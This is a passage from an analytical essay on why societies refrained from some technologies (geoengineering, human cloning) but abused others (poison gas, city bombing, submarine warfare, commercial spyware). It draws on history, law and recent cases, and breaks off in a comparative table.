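Cooling the planet with reflective particles is much more practical than steering a storm. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Copying this effect would take a fleet of special aircraft and, by common estimates, billions of dollars a year, which many governments could afford. ENMOD would not prohibit it, because its purpose would be peaceful.

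Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would be a clumsy weapon, because the particles spread around the world and would cool the attacker too. The greater danger is probably harm without hostile intent. Climate models suggest that spraying only in the northern hemisphere could cause drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A government that did this to protect its own people from heat could ruin harvests across the Sahel without violating ENMOD, which bans only hostile uses of environmental modification.

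No government is known to have tried to cool the planet this way, which is part of why AI Impacts counts geoengineering as a valuable technology that people turned down. Restraint on experiments has weakened, though. Harvard gave up its SCoPEx project in 2024, but in 2025 a British government research agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to a climate-cooling programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

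Private companies have been less patient. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate. Stardust, a more serious company founded by former Israeli government scientists, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles and a system for spraying them. It says it would deploy them only for governments.

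Both companies show how quickly a few people can get around a scientific taboo. Researchers may fear for their reputations, but a start-up can raise money from investors who think the taboo is a mistake. Stardust's promise to wait for governments still matters because it leaves the decision to deploy with states.

Some governments have responded with bans. Mexico announced one in 2023, after Make Sunsets launched balloons there without permission. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024. Florida followed in 2025 with a law that also covers cloud seeding and carries up to five years in prison. That July, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced a bill to make weather modification a crime throughout the United States.

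The American bans are weak evidence for the restraint view. Many of their supporters falsely believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying the public with chemicals. A ban based on that belief can still stop a real project, but it doesn't show that voters weighed the benefits of a cooler climate and chose to give them up. The ban also might not last if voters came to want those benefits badly. A government facing heatwaves that killed hundreds of thousands of its citizens would be under far more pressure to start spraying to cool the climate than any government has been so far.

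## Human reproductive cloning

Human reproductive cloning means producing a child with the same nuclear genes as someone living or dead. A fertility clinic could try it without any government's help, whereas governments decided whether to use blinding lasers, germs and rainmaking. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although Dolly the cloned sheep was born thirty years ago. Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit, drew similar condemnation, yet a scientist in China did it in 2018. Comparing the two is a better test of why people hold back than looking at cloning alone.

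### How nuclear transfer works, and why it fails

To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell. They then stimulate the egg to divide as if a sperm had fertilized it. If the embryo survives for several days, they can transfer it to a surrogate mother. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* traces the method to frog embryos made in 1952, but Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Scientists can also keep the embryo in the laboratory and take stem cells from it, a procedure usually called therapeutic cloning.

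The method fails so often because a skin cell's DNA carries chemical marks that switch genes on or off to suit skin. An embryo needs a different pattern of marks, and the egg's machinery has only a few days to reset them. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared cloned monkey embryos with embryos made by injecting sperm into eggs. The clones had lost marks that normally silence the mother's copy of certain genes, and their placentas were overgrown and calcified. Losses of cloned rhesus fetuses peaked around day 40 of pregnancy, compared with about day 140 for fetuses conceived by sperm injection.

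| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 | Lived six years |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018, from fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | Both survived |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018, from adult cells | 181 | 42 | 2 | Both died soon after birth |
| Rhesus macaque, 2024, standard method | 484 | 96 | 1 | Died within a day |
| Rhesus macaque, 2024, with replaced placenta cells | 11 | 7 | 1 | Healthy past the age of two |

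These figures make the method look slightly more successful than it is, because many embryos die before transfer. Dolly's makers started with 277 eggs. Liao and colleagues started with 113 cloned embryos to get their healthy monkey. They took the cells that would become the fetus out of the cloned embryos and put them inside the outer layer of normally fertilized embryos, since that layer could form a working placenta.

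Clones that survive birth are often ill. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports that 18,649 transferred cloned embryos produced 318 piglets, of which 75 were stillborn and only 97 were healthy.

If human cloning went as badly as the standard rhesus attempt, a clinic would need almost 500 eggs and 100 surrogate mothers to produce one baby, who would die within a day. A typical round of IVF (in vitro fertilization) yields perhaps 10 to 20 eggs, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), so the clinic would need at least 25 donors. Humans might be easier to clone than monkeys. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos that grew long enough to supply stem cells, so the early steps work in people, but nobody has shown that the later ones do.

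### National bans and a failed treaty

The strongest international rule is the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead". It took effect in March 2001, and the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 states that have ratified it. France and Italy signed but never ratified it, and Germany and Britain never signed it, though all four ban reproductive cloning in their own laws.

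Elsewhere the law is patchy. In the early 2000s, the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* reported that fewer than 30 of 191 countries had outlawed reproductive cloning. Later counts usually put the number at about 70. In the United States, Congress considered several bills after Dolly's birth but enacted none of them, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Some states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that nobody may try human cloning without its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds.

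*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004), a survey of 30 countries, found that a country without a cloning statute may still regulate cloning. China, for example, relied on ministerial rules at the time. It made it a crime to implant a cloned or gene-edited human embryo only in 2021, after the gene-editing scandal.

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes the four years of dispute that followed. Some governments feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of therapeutic cloning, which destroys embryos. Others wanted to allow therapeutic cloning and would not accept a total ban.

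The Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, which lets each government decide how much cloning that covers. The vote on 8 March 2005 was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, China and India opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration, objecting that it might seem to forbid therapeutic cloning too (United Nations, 2005). Singapore's delegate complained that everyone still agreed on banning reproductive cloning, but that others had "hijacked" the effort.

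UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, tried again in 2008. Its working group recommended a treaty, dropped the idea the next year and revived it in 2010. Member states could not agree and abandoned the subject in 2011. They were more favourable by 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress.

A global treaty therefore can't explain why nobody has cloned a person. National laws may have helped, but for years most countries had none, and a determined cloner could have moved to one of those countries.

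### Claims of cloned babies

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. A DNA test comparing the baby with the woman she was supposedly cloned from could have quickly settled whether the claim was true. Clonaid promised a test but never allowed one. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, claimed to have started cloned pregnancies but never produced a baby or any evidence.

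Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist based in Kentucky, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women and that none had a lasting pregnancy. Nobody confirmed his claim. If Zavos was telling the truth, at least one person tried to clone a human and failed, rather than choosing not to try.

Interest has since faded. Vaughn (2026), who published a 2020 interview with Zavos in *The Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out*, remarked that the public had hardly discussed the subject for about sixteen years. In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but as Landymore (2026) explained in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, he had only had stem cells made from his own cells. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby.

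### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born the following year.

Scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. Mullin (2025), in *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, reports two of their objections: the technology was too new for human reproduction, and the change amounted to genetic enhancement. The fathers had HIV, but clinics can already prevent them from passing it on by washing the sperm, so the children gained little from the risk. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place. It can also edit only some of an embryo's cells, and a test on a few cells may not reveal this.

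He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Several leading scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. A survey summarized in Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries, and 75 of them prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

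No further edited births are publicly known, but companies have become interested. Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, was the first company to announce that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies (NPR, August 2025). Undark reports that it shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and follow the law. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the company was trying to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks.

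The investors in a rival company, Preventive, include the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the company has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. In the United States, Congress has for about a decade included a clause in its annual spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, also forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans. A company could avoid the American law by working abroad more easily than it could avoid the licence terms.

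The science is advancing too. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments that edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. At a 2025 meeting in California, the biotech founder Max Berry said that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. Both estimates could be right, because someone could implant edited embryos before it is responsible to do so.

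### Why one happened and the other didn't

The clearest difference between the two cases is technical difficulty. By He's own account, he used 11 embryos in six attempts before achieving the twin pregnancy. That is close to ordinary IVF, because editing adds little more than an injection to the usual procedure. An embryo can also grow into a living baby when the editing goes partly wrong, whereas a badly reprogrammed clone usually dies. He could therefore announce a birth without mastering the technique, which a cloner almost certainly couldn't do.

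Parents' demand explains much less, because it seems small in both cases. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would otherwise be sure to pass on one of 19 genetic disorders. Cloning might appeal to people who produce no eggs or sperm, or to parents who have lost a child. Some people pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dead dog, so a market for human clones is conceivable, but nobody knows how large it would be.

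Investors do see a difference between editing and cloning, because editing might one day offer healthier or more intelligent children, and cloning offers no comparable improvement. Berry told the California meeting that enhancement was editing's only real use. Experts doubt that editing can do much for traits like intelligence, which depend on very many genes, but a company can raise money on the possibility.

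Cloning and embryo editing both have substitutes. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo, and most infertile people can have a child with donated eggs or sperm. This helps explain why few patients demand that governments lift the bans. It doesn't explain why only editing happened, especially since the couples in He's experiment had a safe alternative.

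This is a problem for the usefulness view, which predicts restraint where patients gain so little. Its supporters can answer that the experiment was useful to He Jiankui, who apparently expected it to make him famous. That seems right, but it means usefulness has to be judged from the position of whoever makes the decision, since a technology that offers society almost nothing can still appeal to an ambitious scientist.

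Professional sanctions failed to deter He, perhaps because he misjudged them. The rule against editing was also less clear than the rule against cloning. In 2017 the American national academies had said that trials of heritable editing might be acceptable under strict conditions, and He claimed to have met such conditions. No comparable body had encouraged cloners. His imprisonment may have discouraged imitators, but it is hard to separate that effect from scientists' own doubts about safety. Professional sanctions are also less likely to deter a company founder who doesn't need a university post or a research grant.

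Secrecy was easier for He Jiankui than it would be for someone trying to clone a human. His experiment needed a handful of couples and a cooperative clinic. Several scientists abroad knew something of his plans and didn't report him, and the public learned of the experiment only when a journalist found the trial documents just before his announcement. If human cloning succeeded as rarely as monkey cloning has, an attempt would involve dozens of egg donors and surrogates, and many of the surrogates would miscarry. Any of these women could reveal the project.

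Low success rates also make secrecy harder and defying the profession riskier, so technical difficulty probably accounts for most of the contrast. But scientists have also shown some restraint. Laboratories that can clone monkeys or make cloned human embryos have the best chance of cloning a person, and none is known to have tried. If the placenta replacement method becomes reliable, human cloning will be a better test. If cloning became about as easy as IVF and still nobody cloned a person for twenty years, difficulty would no longer be a plausible explanation.

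### Whether cloning is an abuse

The European protocol calls the deliberate creation of genetically identical people "a misuse of biology and medicine" because it treats them as instruments. Other opponents worry about psychological harm to the child. Parents might expect a clone to repeat the life of the person they copied, or the clone might feel trapped by knowing how that life went.

Defenders of cloning appeal to reproductive freedom and to the hopes of infertile people. They can also point to identical twins, who share their genes and still become different people. The psychological objection depends more on how parents would treat a clone than on its genes. Some members of UNESCO's own bioethics committee found it too weak to justify a ban.

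Both sides mostly agree that trying to clone a person now would be wrong because of the danger to mothers and children. With today's methods, it would count as abuse as defined here, because it would be deliberate, break a widely held norm and probably cause serious harm. If the method became safe, cloning a person would still break the norm, but people would disagree about whether it caused serious harm.

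If safe cloning would harm nobody, cloning is a weaker counterexample to the claim that people abuse every powerful technology. Its absence shows that people can leave a possible technology unused, which counts against the inevitability view's prediction that somebody will build it. But it is weak evidence that people would refrain from something harmful.

Cloning is also a doubtful example of a powerful technology. A cloned baby takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up, and gives its maker no obvious power over anyone. Gene editing is a better example, since a harmful change could pass to many descendants and a successful enhancement could give some families a lasting advantage. He Jiankui's experiment broke the norm, but it is still unknown whether it seriously harmed the three children, because no independent team has published a full study of their health.

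## Where abuse followed

He Jiankui broke the rule against editing embryos, and nobody is known to have copied him. By contrast, many governments committed each of four other abuses: using poison gas, bombing cities, attacking merchant ships with submarines and misusing commercial spyware. They included democracies and governments that had promised not to. These four cases are the strongest evidence for the view that abuse is inevitable.

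| | Available from | Abuse began no later than | Scale | Has restraint returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Late 19th century | 1915 | About 90,000 dead in the First World War | Mostly, with serious violations |
| City bombing | About 1911 | 1914 | Hundreds of thousands of civilians dead in the Second World War | Partly |
| Submarines against merchant ships | About 1900 | 1915 | Thousands of ships sunk in each world war | Apparently, but with few tests |
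| Commercial spyware | About 2011 | 2016 | 1,400 people targeted in one 2019 campaign | Little sign of it |

Armies were less restrained than they appear from the dates alone. Factories could make chlorine in bulk long before 1915, but the great powers of Europe didn't fight each other between 1871 and 1914. Once they did, they bombed a city within weeks, declared merchant ships open to attack after about six months, and released chlorine after about nine.

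### Poison gas

Governments made a narrow promise at The Hague in 1899. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covers only "projectiles" whose "sole object" is to spread harmful gas. This wording leaves out canisters and, arguably, any shell that also scatters metal fragments. The declaration binds its parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapses as soon as an outside state joins the war.

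Armies used weaker chemical weapons before they used chlorine. France threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, after its police had used them against a gang of bank robbers, but the gas drifted away in the open air. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops, who did not notice the chemical. In January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the cold made them ineffective. Then, on 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. Scharre and Lamberth report that the cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops, along with many of the Germans releasing it.

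Germany answered protests by arguing that the rule did not cover gas released from canisters. This was a poor defence, since Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Britain called the attack illegal, but a few months later it released chlorine at Loos, where the wind blew some of the gas back over British lines. After that, both sides fired gas from artillery and stopped pretending to keep the rule.

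Scharre and Lamberth suggest two reasons why Germany went ahead. By the spring of 1915 every army was desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and nobody yet knew that gas wouldn't break it. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, perhaps partly because American newspapers had described a French poison gas shell that didn't exist. The competitive pressure von Neumann described can arise without a real competitor, and a false rumour may have been enough to create it here.

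By 1918 the warring powers had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on who won. Soldiers with masks usually survived gas attacks.

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and didn't use it against each other's armies. But they hadn't ruled it out. Britain planned to gas any ports that Germany captured in an invasion, because the dockworkers there would have no masks. The United States considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan. Japan used gas against China, which had none, as Italy had done earlier in Ethiopia. Germany used gas to murder prisoners in the death camps.

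Later users of gas also picked victims who couldn't retaliate with it. Egypt used gas in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops from 1983, causing tens of thousands of casualties, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the Iraqi town of Halabja. Scharre and Lamberth write that both Iran and Iraq used gas extensively in their war, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas but didn't impose sanctions on Iraq for it.

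The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further than earlier rules by banning the production and storage of chemical weapons, and it set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 member states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, though the process relied on them to disclose what they had.

In August 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month. GPPi's *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), a study by a Berlin research institute, counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. About 90% came after the Ghouta attack, so Syria carried out most of its chemical attacks while it was a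 member of the treaty banning them. The institute later classified 349 of the 519 attacks reported up to May 2020 as credibly substantiated or better (GPPi).

Syria could do this partly because it switched to chlorine. Other countries removed and destroyed the chemicals it had declared, but chlorine has ordinary uses such as treating water, so no treaty could remove it from a country. In January 2026, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people they could name, according to *Syria* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

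The government had also hidden some of its old arsenal. Inspectors had suspected this since 2014 and had listed 26 problems with Syria's declaration, of which they had resolved only seven. Their work showed that Assad was lying, but for ten years it couldn't make him stop, and they got real access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that a team sent in May 2026 found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the inspectors now think that over 100 more may have been involved. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the cache included rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*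 (2026).

In Ukraine the gas in question is mostly CS, a tear gas that police may use on crowds but that the convention bans as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench (OPCW, 2024). In February 2025 they found it again in grenades from several incidents, though The Moscow Times (2025) noted that the organisation didn't blame either side. A third round of tests found it in seven samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

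These tests identify the chemical but not who used it. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of a September 2024 attack. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to link the gas to Russian forces. The evidence included a video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication and that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of evidence met OPCW standards. Good handling makes the samples trustworthy, but the conclusion that Russian forces used the gas came from Ukraine, a party to the war.

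Ukraine counts more than 14,000 incidents since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. Officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Russia denied that too.

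CS, a tear gas, rarely kills by itself, but Western intelligence services believe that Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. American troops used tear gas in much the same way in Vietnam, before the Chemical Weapons Convention banned its use in war. If Ukraine's count of gas attacks is even roughly right, the ban is breaking down for the mildest gases, which were also the first that armies used in 1914.

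### Bombing cities

In 1911, eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight, an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. The Hague rules of 1907 already forbade bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means". Within weeks of war breaking out in 1914, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later made 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain. The raids killed about 1,400 people, very few by the standards of that war, but they terrified London.

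That fear shaped the next twenty years. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet predicted that people under bombardment would rise up and force their governments to end a war. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing did 20 times as much damage to morale as to property. Together, their claims implied that the side that bombed first and hardest would win.

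Diplomats tried to prevent this. In 1923 they drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians. The rules also barred crews from attacking a military target they couldn't hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, however, crews could bomb a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to its people. No government adopted the rules, perhaps because factories, railways and ports were in cities and bombs were very inaccurate. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians.

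Restraint then collapsed over about a year:

1. **September 1939.** President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences and so wasn't "undefended". Poland managed only one air attack on Germany in return.
2. **Winter 1939–40.** Germany was much more careful with Britain, which could hit back. Hitler forbade air attacks on the British navy unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but not targets on land.
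3. **May 1940.** German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain began bombing oil plants, railways and factories in German cities. Its crews were aiming at military targets but often hit whatever was nearby.
4. **Summer 1940.** Germany attacked airfields and aircraft factories in Britain. Hitler kept for himself the decision to order "terror attacks" as a reprisal.
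5. **August and September 1940.** German crews bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler began the Blitz.

Each government could tell itself that it was only responding to the other. Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and emotion, rather than a simple decision by either side that bombing cities was in its interest. Their explanation is convincing for 1940 but less so for the years that followed. In 1941 the Butt Report, a British study of aerial photographs, found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The air force could have stopped bombing Germany at night. Instead, in February 1942 the Air Ministry told it to target the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers. Britain chose this policy deliberately and kept to it for most of the war.

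The Royal Air Force later estimated that more than 20 German cities had been at least 40% destroyed. Japan bombed Chinese cities for years. In March 1945, five months before the atomic bombs, American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. Civilians in Britain and Germany suffered terribly but did not force their governments to make peace, contrary to Douhet's prediction.

Restraint in bombing returned slowly and only in part. American bombing destroyed most of North Korea's cities between 1950 and 1953. In 1977 an addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibited treating a whole city as a single target, and guided bombs have since made it much easier to hit one building. Most air forces now at least claim to aim only at military targets. But Russia has struck Ukrainian cities throughout its invasion. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies came to accept civilian deaths from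 bombing as normal, while the stigma against gas grew stronger.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Naval law treated merchant sailors as civilians even when their cargo helped the enemy. A warship could stop a merchant ship, search it, and seize it if it carried contraband. It could sometimes sink the ship, but had to get the crew to safety first.

Submarines could hardly do any of this. A submarine survived by hiding, and on the surface a merchant ship could sink it by ramming or with a single small gun. It had no room for the crew of a ship it sank, and too few sailors to put aboard a captured one. In 1899 Russia had proposed banning submarines, but the other delegates voted this down because they thought submarines were useful only for defending coasts.

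German submarines mostly obeyed the law at first. The few times they attacked merchant ships, they fired a warning shot, searched the ship and made sure the crew was safe. Britain made this harder. It had started arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill, then the minister for the navy, told Parliament the guns were purely defensive. But the government's instructions allowed captains to fire on a submarine that was pursuing them with obvious hostile intent, even if it had not yet attacked.

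In November 1914 Britain declared the North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. Germany retaliated in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. In May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American.

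American protests brought some restraint. That August, Germany ordered its captains to spare passenger ships unless they gave warning and let everyone get off, and attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of the year. But in January 1917 Germany went back to sinking ships without warning, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States declared war in April.

Governments responded by restating the old rules in the London Protocol of 1936, which required submarines to follow the same law as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats on the open sea usually didn't count as a place of safety. Germany accepted these terms, although they were no easier to follow than they had been in 1918.

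The rules lasted a few weeks. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered his navy to obey them, and that evening a submarine captain, against orders, torpedoed the British liner Athenia and killed more than 100 people. Britain armed its merchant ships again. Radio had made stopping ships more dangerous for submarines, because a stopped ship could now report its position to the nearest warship. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped, and on ships sailing without lights near Britain. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over such attacks, but it ordered its own navy to wage "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" hours after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

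Submarines sank thousands of merchant ships in each world war. In the Second World War, more than 30,000 British merchant sailors died, many in submarine attacks. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules on submarine warfare, but it didn't base his sentence on this, because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

A navy could have obeyed the rule by using submarines only against warships, but that would have meant giving up their most valuable use, and no major navy was willing to do that for long. A defender of the navies could argue that breaking the rule wasn't abuse, because submarines couldn't follow it when attacking merchant ships. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree, since a merchant ship that rams submarines or reports their position is taking part in the fighting.

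No navy is known to have waged such a campaign since 1945. This may be restraint, but there has been no comparable naval war to test that. Attacks on merchant ships have continued. Iran and Iraq hit hundreds of them in the 1980s, and Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking ships in the Red Sea in 2023, both mostly with other weapons.

### Commercial spyware

Spyware companies sell governments software that can break into a phone and secretly read its messages, track its location or switch on its microphone. The best-known product, Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, can infect a phone without the owner tapping on anything. NSO says it sells only to state agencies, for investigating crime and terrorism, and Mexican officials reportedly credited Pegasus with helping to catch the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán.

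Mexico was an early customer of the spyware, in about 2011. In August 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published the first known case of abuse, an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. The delay between sale and abuse was therefore five years at most, and probably shorter, because spyware is designed to go unnoticed.

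The full scale is unknown for the same reason. In 2019 NSO's customers used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling system to target about 1,400 people. WhatsApp said at least 100 of them were journalists, human rights defenders or other members of civil society. Some of the rest may have been the criminals NSO says its software is for. In 2024 Poland's justice minister reported that the previous government had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, though not all of them improperly.

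The abuse is clearer in the case of El Faro, an investigative news outlet in El Salvador. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* that somebody used Pegasus against its staff at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. The journalists' lawyers say the attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations, a pattern that is hard to explain as counterterrorism.

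Ellul thought that police surveillance would spread to everyone without anybody choosing tyranny. Spyware spread more deliberately, because a customer has to pick each target. A security service that answers to the president can easily decide that the president's critics are a threat. The company selling the spyware has little reason to check, since it would lose a customer.

Governments have mostly responded by restricting the sellers. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangered national security or that foreign governments had used against activists. In 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on people behind Intellexa, a rival company, but lifted them for three people in December 2025. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that spyware from another company, Paragon, had targeted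 about 90 users, including journalists. American immigration authorities still revived a contract with Paragon later that year.

European rules also have gaps. An EU law that took effect in August 2025 limits the use of spyware against journalists but allows exceptions for serious crimes. Since 2024, Britain and France have led talks on a voluntary code of practice for governments.

The courts have given victims mixed results. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, and in 2025 a California jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the award excessive and cut it to about $4 million, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. She also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. By June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, was accusing NSO of ignoring the order, according to HWSW's Hungarian report *Fittyet hány az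 amerikai bíróság ítéletére a Pegasus fejlesztője* (2026).

In October 2026 Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp hadn't proved this. She said the company had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence (Smalley 2026: *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp may have feared that explaining how it catches spyware would help NSO avoid being caught. Arms inspections involve a similar trade-off between transparency and security.

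El Faro's journalists did worse in their case against NSO, which a federal court in California dismissed for lack of jurisdiction on 30 September 2026. They had also wanted the court to make NSO name the customer who ordered the attacks. They plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

Victims in Britain have better prospects, because they may be able to sue a foreign government that spied on them. The UK Supreme Court has ruled that Bahrain can't claim immunity from a suit by exiled dissidents (Pundyk, 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*). But the ruling concerns surveillance on British soil, so it offers little to a journalist whose own government hacks her phone in her own country.

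## What separated restraint from abuse

Seven factors might explain why people mostly held back from using blinding lasers, biological weapons, environmental modification and human cloning, but widely abused poison gas, city bombing, submarines and spyware. The table scores each case for the period when people had to decide. Where records show what they believed at the time, the scores are based on those beliefs. The first four rows are the cases of restraint.

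| | Advantage to the user | Substitutes | Could victims retaliate? | Clear line? | Easy to detect? | Capable actors | In service when limits were set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest: soldiers couldn't confirm hits | Good: dazzlers, guided weapons | Yes: small lasers would spread | Partly: dazzlers blur it | Partly: injuries show, design intent doesn't | Few: at least the US and China | No: prototypes and a first contract |
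| Biological weapons, since 1945 | Disputed: deadly but slow and erratic | Good for nuclear states | Often, by other means | Clear for use, blurred for research | No: outbreaks can look natural | Several states | Hardly in 1925, yes before 1972 |
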